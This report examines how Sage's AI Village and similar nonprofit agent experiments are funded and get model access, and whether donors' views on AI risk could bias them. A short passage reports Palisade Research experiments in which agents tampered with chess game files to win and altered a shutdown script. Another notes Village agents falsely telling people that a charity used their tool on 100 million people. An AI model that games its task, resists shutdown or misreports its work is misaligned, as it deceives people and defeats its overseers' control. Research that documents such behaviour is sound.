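# Philanthropic Funding and Model Access in Nonprofit AI Agent Experiments

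## Nonprofit agent experiments and what they need to run

The AI Village is a public experiment in which a group of AI models, each with its own computer and an internet connection, work toward goals that people set for them, such as raising money for charity or organizing a party. Sage, a UK-based nonprofit, runs it through AI Digest, its project for explaining what current AI systems can do, and has also called it the Agent Village. It is different from the AI Village at DEF CON, the hacker conference in Las Vegas, where volunteers hold events on AI security.

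Sage is one of a handful of nonprofits that run AI agents on long or open-ended tasks and publish the results. These groups depend largely on grants, often from people with stated views about the risks of AI, and they can study only the models they have access to. Either fact could bias which models they choose or how their published accounts describe the models' behavior.

### Agents, scaffolds and APIs

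A language model on its own takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as answer. The software that gives the model prompts, memory and tools is called the scaffold. The scaffold sends requests to the model over the internet through an API (application programming interface), which returns the model's replies in a form that other software can read. Developers, the companies that train and supply the models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, usually charge by the amount of text processed. An experimenter who "runs" Claude or GPT has the scaffold and the logs, but the model stays on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls.

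As Sage's director Adam Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* (June 2026), each turn of the Village's loop starts with a prompt containing Sage's description of the agent's situation and tools, then the agent's own memory, then the latest chat messages and the agent's recent actions, with the reasoning behind them. The agent replies in a fixed format that uses one tool, for instance to click at certain coordinates or send a message to the group chat. A server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends it to the agent in a new prompt.

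A model can take in only so much text at once, so the agent cannot keep a full record of recent events in view. Every 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to "consolidate" by writing down what to keep. The note goes at the end of its memory, and the agent starts a new session with only that memory. When the memory gets too long, the agent has to condense it. The agent can also ask a search tool a question, which another model answers from the chat transcript for the relevant dates.

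This loses information. Binksmith says an agent will sometimes lose the fact that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich's essay for the magazine Asterisk, describes a subtler loss. After enough rounds of summary, a conclusion loses the doubt that went with it, so a later session treats "I checked this" as settled fact. Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer, though she has also written a guest post for Sage's newsletter.

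Every model gets nearly the same scaffold. Binksmith said in *The AI Village*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the first version was adapted from computer-use software Anthropic had released. Claude models were good at judging where to click on a screen, but older models from other companies were not, so Sage gave those other models a function that returned a button's coordinates. Gemini agents still get a reminder to use it. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so it uses only text commands.

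Sage put a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 into the Village to see whether the scaffold was holding models back. This copy ran in a scaffold based on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and Sage noticed no major difference over four months. The result is mildly reassuring, but it was an impression rather than a measurement, and it covered only one model from one developer.

### A week in the Village

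The week of June 8, 2026 shows the parts working together. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) describes the week day by day. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summary, which carries a warning that it might contain inaccuracies, so the small details deserve some caution.

On Monday, Shoshannah Tekofsky of Sage used the group chat to end the previous goal, split the agents between two chat rooms and set the next task. One room, #best, usually holds the most capable model from each of the leading developers and the best open-source model. That week it had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They were asked to organize an event in San Francisco that humans could attend. The other eleven agents, in #rest, got the goal "Surprise each other!" Sage also arranged for Larissa Schiavo, who runs events in the city, to help the organizers. She would spend up to $1,000 on their behalf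 and could object to their plans.

By mid-afternoon the agents had chosen a hall and a date, and Schiavo had signed the rental agreement. On Tuesday a new agent, Claude Fable 5, joined, reviewed the event materials as if it were a shy guest, and found several faults. On Wednesday staff gave the agents a way to host interactive websites, and the agents built a page where guests could post haikus to be projected on a wall. The agents rehearsed on Thursday while Schiavo did the shopping, and on Friday she tested the projector and microphones at the hall.

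Fable 5 could not take part in the party because Anthropic had suspended all access to the model in response to a US government export control directive. Of the more than 70 people who had signed up, 15 came on Saturday night. Opus 4.8 was consolidating its memory when its opening cue arrived and took 69 seconds to respond. Later, a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, and three agents confidently misidentified it as three different things.

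How much of this is the agents' own work depends on what counts as help. Binksmith says Sage sends a kickoff message and perhaps one to four steering messages a week. Staff write to the agents when the scaffold breaks, when an agent is understandably confused, and sometimes when the group has strayed far from its goal. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* (July 2026) describes a recent case in which the agents had to train a model to lead them. They started with one too small to navigate the Village, so Sage asked them to stop and suggested Kimi K2.6.

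The count of one to four messages dates from when the agents ran 20 hours a week. The later version of the AI Village newsletter's FAQ repeats it, although the hours have since doubled. The count also excludes the automated nudges that the scaffold sends to idle agents, the new tools that staff hand out midweek and, in the June case, a professional event organizer with a budget. Nobody dictates the agents' next action, which is a real kind of autonomy, but they get a good deal of support.

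Before an agent writes to a real person or posts on a site meant for humans, it has to submit the recipient and the text to Sage, which approves the message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. Sage introduced the rule after agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. For example, in the autumn of 2025, according to AI Digest's timeline, the agents emailed more than 50 NGOs about a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, then sent over 120 marketing emails for a puzzle game. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, answered the first campaign with a polite and probably automated rejection. By the end of that campaign, Kozobarich found, agents were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

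Agents need no approval to reply to people who wrote first or to contact AIs outside the Village. According to Binksmith, the approval rule relies on instructions, with a refused agent getting a prompt that tells it not to go ahead.

### From four agents to twenty-seven

Sage started the Village in April 2025 with four agents. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* lists their models as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. The agents ran for two hours a day. In *Introducing the AI Village*, Binksmith announced their goal, which was to raise as much money for charity as they could. They raised $1,984 in 38 days. Newer models had replaced three of the original four by the end of April. In June the agents held their first live event, a story reading in a San Francisco park that drew about two dozen people. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village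 in 2025?* counts 16 goals in the first nine months.

For the first few months, anyone watching could write in the group chat. Viewers helped stuck agents get moving again, sent agents on errands and sometimes trolled them. Sage closed the chat to the public in August 2025, once newer models could manage alone, which makes results from before and after the change hard to compare. When Sage repeated the fundraiser in 2026 with much stronger models, the agents raised $510. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the smaller total mainly to people, who had been the main source of donations the first time and were less excited to follow along the second time.

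The daily run rose to three hours in July 2025 and four in October. Tekofsky announced eight in her kickoff message of June 29, 2026, which is reproduced in AI Digest's *Compete to be the best AI Assistant!* (2026). The number of agents also grew, because Sage now adds new models and seldom retires old ones. Hindustan Times counted 11 some months into the project, and Binksmith gave "over 15" in June 2026. Kozobarich, writing after the move to eight hours, reports 27, the highest figure. If all 27 run for the full eight hours, they total 216 agent-hours a day, compared with eight at the start.

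### METR and Palisade Research

Tekofsky calls the Village a field experiment and compares it to anthropology. Other nonprofits run agents in more controlled tests, where researchers set the task and environment in advance and can repeat a run many times.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent in 2023. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. To calculate it, METR gives agents a set of tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. This gives others a number for comparing models, which the Village does not offer.

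Palisade Research, also a nonprofit in California, runs small experiments that each test for one worrying behavior. In 2025 its researchers told agents to win at chess against a very strong engine and found that some tampered with the files that stored the game. In another experiment that year, models received a notice partway through a set of math problems that their computer was about to shut down, and some altered the shutdown script.

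### Staff, computing, models and an audience

All three groups need the same four things.

| Input | What it covers | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Building the scaffold, designing tasks, watching the agents, writing up results | Donors and foundations, by paying salaries; volunteers and guest writers for some of it |
| Computing | The agents' own machines, storage, web services | Cloud companies, at full price or a discount |
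| Model access | Use of the models, before or after public release | The developer or a cloud company that resells its models; for open models, anyone with suitable hardware |
| Audience | Viewers, journalists, officials, other researchers | The public and the press; no single supplier |

Money buys most of what these experiments need, and most of it comes from grants, but money does not always secure model access. Developers give only some experimenters API credits (free or discounted use of a model through the developer's API) or early access (use of a model before its public release). Ordinary paid access is open to nearly everyone, but it can stop. Fable 5 was suspended for three weeks and returned to the Village only around the start of July, so no grant would have brought it to the June party. Open models such as Kimi K2.6 carry less of this risk because anyone can keep a copy of the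 published model.

A shortage of money can interrupt an agent's work. On June 5, in AI Digest's *Follow your leader!* (2026), one agent ran out of credits in mid-afternoon, and its team did reviews until the credits came back.

The Village needs an audience because its job is to inform people, and in 2025 its viewers also helped the agents and gave to their charities. Part of the audience now does research. Sage has released more than a year of the agents' transcripts, and AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people who analyze them. The same page lists OpenAI among the institutions where its readers work, so a developer that supplies the models can also have employees who read what Sage writes about them.

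### The charge of bias

Someone who suspects these experimenters of bias has to establish four premises:

1. The experimenter depends on a supporter, such as a donor or a developer.
2. The supporter has a view or an interest that bears on the results.
3. The dependence selects or influences the work.
4. The effect reaches the choice of models or the description of their behavior.

In this report, an experimenter depends on a supplier if the supplier provides a large share of something the experimenter needs, is hard to replace, and can stop providing it at will. Accepting someone's money is not enough by itself to count as dependence.

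"Selects" and "influences" refer to two different mechanisms. There would be a selection effect if a donor who worries about AI funded the Village because it already publishes stories of agents going wrong. Sage would not change what it writes, but more such stories would be published than otherwise. There would be an influence effect, which is a more serious accusation, if Sage cut an embarrassing episode about a developer's model for fear of losing access to the next one. A wider mix of funders would help against selection, while influence calls for protecting the experimenter's independence, meaning its ability to choose what to test and publish what it finds without a supporter's consent or fear of losing support.

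Bias in description is the hardest kind to catch because it can come from the choice of episodes, words and comparisons. Every sentence about the coat hanger could be accurate, and the reader could still get a lopsided idea of what the agents can do.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. An experimenter might rely on one opinionated donor and still publish what it would have published otherwise. Donors might also decide which groups exist without affecting which models those groups test. The following sections test the premises one at a time, starting with funding.

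## Who pays for the AI Village

The three tests of Sage's dependence on a donor are how much of its income the donor provides, how hard the donor would be to replace, and how free the donor is to stop giving. They simplify resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations* to explain how outsiders gain power over an organization by controlling what it needs.

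A donor has to pass all three tests. A foundation that pays 80 percent of a charity's bills has little power over it if five other donors are ready to replace it. A donor who gives 5 percent can stop giving without doing much damage.

### What Sage asked for and what it got

AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, a funding appeal last updated in June 2025, gives the fullest account of Sage's finances. It describes three possible budgets for the twelve months from May 2025. "Continuation", at $0.8 million, would keep AI Digest at its existing size, with the equivalent of 2.75 full-time staff, outside help with operations, $10,000 for marketing and $50,000 for running models. "Growth", at $1.5 million, would add two researchers or engineers and allow a major release once or twice a month instead of every six to eight weeks. "Ambitious growth", at $2.3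 million, would bring the team to 6.75 full-time equivalents so that Sage could explain events quickly if AI progress sped up sharply. Running the Village around the clock would cost another $500,000 a year, unless developers covered it with research credits.

Running models accounts for about 6 percent of the Continuation budget, so Sage needs donors mainly to pay people. The budgets cover all of AI Digest, including its explainers, but not Sage's forecasting tools, for which Sage was raising money separately.

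Sage's largest known donor is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy describes one grant to Sage as support for AI Digest's explainers and demos. Another grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Sage Software Tools for Forecasting*, paid for Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions, which help people record and improve their predictions. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also lists a small contract in *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions*.

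Much of the remaining information about 2025 funding comes from the donors' own announcements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published its decision in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists grants by its regrantors, people who distribute a budget from the platform at their own discretion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who advises Sage on the Village, announced a gift in *My pitch for the AI Village* (Kokotajlo, 2025). Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, mentioned his own gift in a comment on Sage's appeal.

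| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $550,000 | AI Digest | Paid |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $550,000 | Forecasting tools | Paid |
| 2024 | SFF | $10,000 | Not stated | Paid |
| Undated | Open Philanthropy, via Good Ventures | $7,275 | Forecasting questions about AI in 2025 | Contract awarded |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $170,000 | General support | Recommended, with $20,000 of it paid early |
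| June–December 2025 | Four Manifund regrantors | About $97,000 | AI Digest | Granted |
| Mid-2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | $100,000 | AI Village | Pledged |
| Mid-2025 | Foresight Institute | $100,000 | AI Village | Expected |
| 2025 | Erik Jenner | $25,000 | AI Digest | Paid, by his account |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $600,000–$800,000 | AI Digest | Indicated, outcome unconfirmed |

The $170,000 from SFF includes a $20,000 speculation grant, an advance that SFF paid early and subtracts from the final award.

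The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on new technologies, may have paid its $100,000 grant by the time Kokotajlo's essay, *My pitch for the AI Village*, came out. Sage wrote in its appeal that Foresight "expects to make" the grant, but in a comment under the essay, someone from Sage listed the $100,000 among money Sage had received.

Leaving out the unconfirmed last row, the 2025 entries come to about $492,000.

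### Open Philanthropy's share

Sage reported $1,496,441 in contributions on its 2024 tax return, according to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' returns. Open Philanthropy's two grants would be about 74 percent of that.

However, the contributions figure seems to include money from the previous year. Sage entered zero as its opening balance, although it had finished 2023 with $267,616 in the bank. Subtracting that amount leaves $1,228,825 in contributions. Adding the $5,400 that Sage earned from its services gives $1,234,225, which matches the total support Sage reported elsewhere in the same return. Open Philanthropy therefore probably supplied about 90 percent of that year's donations, assuming that both grants arrived in full during 2024.

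The public copy withholds donors' names. After the Open Philanthropy grants and SFF's $10,000, about $119,000 remains without a known source.

Sage received no donations in 2023. Siviq's copy of that year's return shows $230,053 in spending, almost all of it from savings. Spending tripled to $698,647 in 2024, the year before the Village opened, and Open Philanthropy's grants made up nearly all the new money that year.

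The estimate for 2025 relies on a conversation with Sage's grant investigator at Open Philanthropy, the staff member assessing its request. Sage wrote in its appeal that the investigator was sympathetic to funding Continuation in full or to giving $100,000 to $200,000 less. Sage called this tentative and hoped to hear more in late June. A $600,000 grant would be 55 percent of AI Digest's listed funding for 2025, and an $800,000 grant would be 62 percent.

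Those percentages are based on the assumption that Sage spent all of SFF's general support on AI Digest. If Sage spent none of it there, Open Philanthropy's share would be 65 to 71 percent. If Open Philanthropy gave nothing, SFF would have been the largest donor, with 35 percent.

The Village is still running, but that doesn't show that the grant came through. In May 2025, Sage had enough money to last until about February 2026, and at the Continuation rate, the other $492,000 would have covered roughly seven more months, into the autumn of 2026. Sage has probably been spending faster than that, because the Village now runs for twice as many hours as it did in late 2025, with more agents. Some further money therefore seems likely, but it could have come from another funder. A return for 2025 would at least show the total.

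### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chose Sage

SFF's 2025 round distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to found Skype. The fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". It worked as follows:

1. A group could ask for a speculation grant before the main round. If SFF approved the request, reviewers on every track could consider the group's application. This is how Sage got into the round.
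2. Twelve reviewers, known as Recommenders, assessed the applications. Six sat on the Main Track, three on the Fairness Track and three on the Freedom Track.
3. Each Recommender gave each applicant a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. For example, a small group's first $50,000 might keep it open while the next $50,000 bought something less urgent. The Recommenders discussed their curves and revised them.
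4. Tallinn drew curves for the Recommenders themselves, to express how much he valued letting each of them direct the next dollar.
5. Software used both sets of curves to simulate many ways of handing out the money. It also created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which averaged the curves of all twelve people with equal weight.
6. Tallinn could then make final adjustments. A group's total was the sum of what it got from the three tracks and the synthetic mean.

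All of Sage's $170,000 came from the Freedom Track, and none came from the Main Track, the Fairness Track or the synthetic mean. The Freedom Track's three Recommenders were Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz and a third who chose to stay anonymous.

The Freedom Track's name is weak evidence of why its Recommenders liked Sage. The Survival and Flourishing Fund noted that Recommenders often crossed track boundaries that year, which made the labels less meaningful. Freedom Track Recommenders were expected to give out $2 million to $4 million but recommended $13.99 million. Sage's money was for general support, so Sage did not have to spend it on work related to freedom.

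The result suggests that Sage had narrow support. The S-Process favors projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects everyone finds acceptable, so one enthusiast may have been enough. The Main Track gave Sage nothing, even though one of its Recommenders, Nathan Labenz, interviewed Binksmith on The Cognitive Revolution that year. Sage had also missed out in SFF's main round the year before, so it can hardly treat this money as steady income.

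### A small pool of donors

SFF's 2025 round also funded METR and Palisade Research, the other two experimenters, and the Foresight Institute, one of Sage's donors. It funded the AI Futures Project too, the group led by Kokotajlo that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control within a few years.

| Group | Total recommended | Part conditional on other donations |
|---|---|---|
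| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $500,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| Foresight Institute | $175,000 | None |
| Sage | $170,000 | None |

The conditional part is a matching pledge, in which Tallinn promised these three groups one dollar for each dollar they raised from someone else before a deadline. The pledges are partly meant to make groups less reliant on a single source. METR's total is three times Sage's, but only $120,000 of it was unconditional, which is less than Sage got.

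Tallinn's money reaches all three experimenters, so their survival doesn't reflect three separate judgments by donors that this kind of work is worth doing. If he lost interest in agent experiments, all three would be affected, though METR and Palisade might be affected less if other donors claimed the match.

Coefficient Giving also funds Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Epoch's *Support us* lists five grants from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, the latest for $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch names every donor who gives $70,000 or more. The AI Digest page about Sage invites donations but names no funders, so readers have to find the appeal on Manifund to learn who they are.

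Almost anyone in this field would find it hard to replace Coefficient Giving as a funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running list of grantmakers, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety giving at about $400 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, the next funder on the list, gave $60 million. Sage's other 2025 donors together gave less than the low end of what Open Philanthropy's investigator had in mind.

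Other donors have also been slow to fund the Village. Joel Becker, the regrantor who gave it the most, wrote in comments on the appeal that traditional funders were too unambitious about it. He thought they saw it as a way to publicize AI and should have seen it as science. When he committed the last of his budget, he was disappointed that the Village was still a "non-consensus pick". Kokotajlo guessed that AI safety funders should spend $4 million a year on it, and several readers objected. One called the Village "essentially a good capabilities benchmark" and preferred to fund other things.

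In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) simulated how its Recommenders would distribute another $15 million. METR would have received $1.21 million more, Palisade $460,000 and the AI Futures Project $220,000. Sage was not on the list. It could still have received a small amount, since SFF left out amounts that were both under $100,000 and under a tenth of what a group had asked for. But SFF could not have replaced Open Philanthropy's funding, even with a much bigger budget.

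The pool of philanthropic money is growing. The *Bulletin* forecasts that Longview will give $350 million in 2026 and that the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, will give $250 million. More money should make each donor easier to replace, but if Sage replaced Open Philanthropy with the OpenAI Foundation, its main donor would be tied to a company whose models Sage tests.

### What donors can withdraw

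Donors seldom take back money they have given, so their power over Sage comes mostly from deciding whether to give again. In June 2025, Sage had about eight months of money left and was waiting for Open Philanthropy's answer. Sage wanted to keep at least a year's worth, partly to help with hiring. If Open Philanthropy had refused, Sage would have had to find several hundred thousand dollars quickly or let people go, though the Village would not have closed immediately.

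Sage's reserves gave it some protection. It held $807,802 at the end of 2024, more than it had spent that year. It had also got through 2023 on savings, though its budget was much smaller then and it was not running the Village. Reserves like these give a nonprofit time to look for other donors, which matters most if it has just published something its main donor dislikes.

Tallinn could depart from the S-Process's recommendations. The fund warned that some might never become grants, for instance if the logistics proved too difficult. He could also support groups the process had not endorsed.

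Donors can try to influence how their money is spent without threatening to withdraw it. Becker asked Sage to set his first donation aside for the Village, but made the request non-binding to leave room for the team's judgment. Kokotajlo wrote that his $100,000 would let the Village run for about eight hours a day instead of two. It reached eight hours only in the summer of 2026. By then it had many more than the four agents Kokotajlo had in mind, so his money may have gone into running more models for less time.

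Open Philanthropy therefore passes all three tests for 2024. It gave most of Sage's income, Sage had no obvious replacement for it, and Open Philanthropy could refuse the next grant. It would pass again in 2025 if it made a grant of the size its investigator indicated. No other known donor provides a large enough share of Sage's income to pass. With Open Philanthropy's grant included, SFF's share would be 13 to 16 percent and Kokotajlo's would be 8 or 9 percent.

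### Donors who are also advisers

Kokotajlo, a donor and adviser, has influence on the Village regardless of the size of his gift. In a footnote to his essay, he says he is "a bit biased" because the Village was largely his idea, which he pitched to Sage in August 2024. The essay also lists features he would like, including teams of agents with conflicting goals and agents that can rewrite their own scaffolds. Sage would probably listen to him even if he stopped giving money.

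Kokotajlo also has close ties to Sage's board. He wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and others. Lifland founded Sage, was president of its board in 2024 and led the work on Open Philanthropy's small forecasting contract.

Two of the four Manifund regrantors made statements about conflicts of interest in their comments on the appeal:

- Becker, who gave $71,700, said he was friends with Lifland and with Misha Yagudin, another member of Sage's board. He called this "nothing serious". He was also working at METR at the time.
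- Thomas Larsen, who gave $10,000, wrote that he had no conflicts. He is one of the authors of *AI 2027*, alongside Lifland and Kokotajlo.

Neel Nanda, who gave $5,000, and Austin Chen, who gave $10,000, made no statement about conflicts of interest. Nanda worked at Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models take part in the Village, but his grant came from his Manifund budget, not Google. Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, also approved Sage's appeal on the platform's behalf. He and Nanda had each granted $5,000 to the *AI 2027* team in May 2025. Jenner, who gave outside Manifund, made no statement about conflicts either.

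Nothing here shows that anyone acted improperly. AI safety is a small field, and the people who know enough to judge an unusual project like the Village are often friends or colleagues of those who run it. These ties make their donations weaker evidence of outside approval than the same number of donations from unconnected people would be. They also give a few people several ways to affect the Village, and a table of income shows only their donations.

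Aaron Ho, Sage's first engineer, was on its board in 2024. He had worked at METR, and by mid-2025 he was an engineer at Meta, which trains its own AI models.

In its 2023 return, Sage reported that officers must declare conflicts of interest every year and stay out of decisions that involve them. In its 2024 return, it answered "no" when asked whether it had a conflict-of-interest policy. That answer may be a mistake, since the same return lists no employees but $302,513 in employee costs. Even if the policy still stands, Sage described it as applying to officers, so it would not cover an adviser who also gives money.

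## Whether funders' views on AI risk shape the work

Sage's main donors have views on AI, and most of them think it could end in disaster. Their views give them a reason to care what Sage publishes. A donor with no views on AI could have little reason to care, even if they paid most of Sage's bills. Two of the fortunes behind the main donors' grants also include shares in Anthropic, whose Claude models take part in the Village, so a donor's fears about AI may conflict with their financial interests.

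### What the donors believe

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, worries mainly about "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes civilization at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Navigating Transformative AI*, it sees a strong possibility that AI systems will soon outperform people at nearly all mental work. It thinks this could bring faster science and better health if people handle it well, and catastrophe if they handle it badly. In *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI*, Rosenfeld (2026), its deputy director for global catastrophic risks, told family and friends why AI's current trajectory worries him. Coefficient Giving published the letter because it wanted more people to have such conversations.

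Open Philanthropy introduced a reading list of its staff's essays by saying that it had no "institutional view" on AI because staff and grantees often disagreed. Staff differ over how likely a disaster is and how soon it might come, but no one argues in the main entries that the danger is too small to be worth a grant. On the list, Ajeya Cotra argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race ahead by the most straightforward route, and Joe Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that AIs will fake good behavior during training to gain power later.

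When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for books, videos and websites about AI, it asked for evidence-based discussion of both good and bad effects. One of its examples was a documentary presenting the cases for and against the idea that powerful AIs might scheme against people. At least on paper, the call favors a careful account of the Village over an alarming one. It also favors work about AI risk over equally careful work about other subjects.

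Tallinn has publicly backed tougher measures. According to doc.surf's *Jaan Tallinn*, a copy of his Wikipedia biography, he signed the March 2023 open letter asking companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That May he signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which issued the open letter and the 2025 call.

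The Foresight Institute, founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology, is more optimistic about technology in general. Its AI safety grants have favored security, technology that connects to the brain, and ways for many AI systems to coexist without one dominating. A village of agents from rival companies fits the last of these areas well.

Kokotajlo's views are the most specific and the most directly relevant to Sage. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, he compares AI development to being driven fast into fog by someone who thinks this is fine. He fears both that people will lose control of AI and that a few executives or politicians will keep control of it and rule everyone else. He also thinks that AIs probably deserve moral consideration and should have rights, and he hoped the Village would help people and AIs treat each other with respect. These views could make him want a sympathetic portrait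 of the agents as much as a frightening one.

Sage's donors agree that advanced AI is dangerous, but a staff member who wanted to please all of them would struggle to work out how.

### How selection works without pressure

A funder's views on AI risk can shape which groups do the work, even if no one alters a finding. Suppose 100 groups apply for money to run agent experiments, and half expect serious risk from AI. If a funder who shares that concern supports 30 percent of those groups and 10 percent of the others, it funds 15 groups that expect serious risk and 5 that do not. The share that expects serious risk rises from 50 percent of applicants to 75 percent of funded groups.

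Multiplying the odds that an applicant is risk-minded by the ratio of the two funding rates gives the same result. Here the odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 3, which gives 3 to 1. If 80 of the 100 applicants had been risk-minded, the odds would have risen from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1, meaning 92 percent of funded groups would be risk-minded. With a funder that had no preference, the share would still have been 80 percent. The beliefs of funded groups therefore reveal little about a funder's preferences unless readers also know the beliefs of the groups it turned down, and funders rarely publish their rejections.

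Funders' views affect what the public reads less than they affect who gets funded. Suppose risk-minded groups build 60 percent of their reports around a troubling episode, and other groups build 30 percent of theirs around one. If all 100 applicants published at the same rate, 45 percent of reports would feature such an episode, compared with 52.5 percent among the 20 funded groups. Funding risk-minded groups at three times the rate of the others would therefore raise the share of these reports by 7.5 percentage points, and every report could still be accurate.

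Critics of AI safety funding make a version of this argument about the whole field. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of automated systems, cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research as a sign that stories about superintelligence influence where money goes. That total shows what the funder cares about, but not whether it rejected equally good work by people who care about something else.

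The Survival and Flourishing Fund provides slightly better evidence because it sorted its 2025 recommendations by type of application. Applications aimed only at fairness received $3.6 million of the $34.3 million total, about a tenth. One of the groups that the Fairness Track supported, Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, received $170,000, the same amount as Sage. So Tallinn's money does reach people with other concerns, but much less of it. Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, called the fund's money "ridiculously contested", and a funder with many more good applicants than it can support can easily choose among them according to its own preferences.

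### What Sage wanted before the money came

In its 2025 appeal for AI Digest, Sage gave priority to the AI capabilities it expected to matter most, such as agency, deception and the ability to speed up AI research itself. Its long-term goal was for AI Digest to become a trusted source during the "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that people struggle to keep up. Sage hoped to inform educated readers and policy professionals, whose opinions would then affect what governments do. The appeal suggests that Sage already shared much of its donors' outlook.

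But appeals are meant to persuade donors, and Sage was still waiting for Open Philanthropy's answer. The appeal alone doesn't show whether Sage got the money because it had these priorities or adopted them because they brought in money.

Earlier work is better evidence. Sage published its explainer *How fast is AI improving?* in 2023, when it was operating on savings, and its founder, Lifland, later co-wrote *AI 2027*. The interest in rapid AI progress therefore predates Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant to AI Digest and came from people inside or close to Sage. The explainer is about speed, so it doesn't show when the interest in deception began.

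On this evidence, the match between Sage's views and its donors' is better explained by donors choosing a like-minded group than by donors changing its views. Open Philanthropy found a small group that already wanted to show people how fast AI was advancing, and funded it to do much more of that.

### Kokotajlo's pitch and the people it failed to persuade

Kokotajlo called the Village a "qualitative benchmark" for what agents can do and what they tend to do without close direction. He compared it to a row of pictures that successive versions of the image generator Midjourney made from the same prompt. The pictures convey progress in a way that a chart of scores does not, and he thought a long-running village could do the same for agents.

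He expected researchers to learn from it, but he also hoped it would have a political effect by leading people who watched the agents to take AI more seriously and look for more evidence. He hoped they would conclude that AI was becoming powerful, that nobody knew how to control it, and that control by a few people would be bad too. In the comments, he called this his main remaining source of hope. If people outside the companies recognized the danger in time, they might end the race to superintelligence and proceed more cautiously.

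Kokotajlo allowed for a public reaction opposite to the one he hoped for, although a donor with such hopes still warrants caution. He argued that people who expect AI to stall or to be easy to control should also support this kind of testing, because it would vindicate them. When a reader complained that the Village made agents seem harmless, he replied that if it led people to expect advanced AI to arrive later, perhaps that was correct and valuable. His own concern was that a poor scaffold might make the agents look less capable than they were.

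Many of the objections to funding the Village came from people who also worry about AI. Some thought it would help developers build stronger models. One cited ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs whose annual contest helped start the modern AI boom by giving researchers a score to beat. Another thought tests of ability did more harm than good unless developers couldn't access them. Kokotajlo answered that the same complaint would apply to METR, whose work he valued, but at least one critic readily agreed that it did.

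Much of this disagreement is about repeatability. A developer's staff would learn little from a story about agents botching a fundraiser. If the Village became a standard test that a developer could run after every change to a model, the developer could train against it. The Village isn't very useful for that at present because its goals and agents keep changing, though the critics were thinking mostly of the larger version that Kokotajlo wanted.

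Others objected to the publicity. A commenter who advises ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, wrote that AI already had plenty of hype and that companies were good at flashy demonstrations. The commenter argued that donors who wanted public support for a pause should pay for campaigning directly. Another commenter feared that people who saw one clumsy performance would decide agents were useless and lose interest. Months later, a reader who had enjoyed the Village lowered their opinion of its benefits because the agents were "just too lovable".

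These exchanges weaken the simple selection account. Worry about AI led Kokotajlo to give, but it led others to argue against giving. The 30 and 10 percent in the example depend on the assumption that risk-minded applicants are interchangeable, but actual donors also have theories about publicity and about what helps developers. A funder who selected for worry alone could just as easily have paid for a campaign, or for a test that developers never see.

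### Science or publicity

Becker complained that other funders treated the Village as publicity and not science. He found it strange that AI models got close to perfect scores on hard technical tests yet couldn't carry out basic experiments, and he thought the Village could explore why. He guessed that Sage's own staff might also see it mainly as communications, though he called this "totally speculative".

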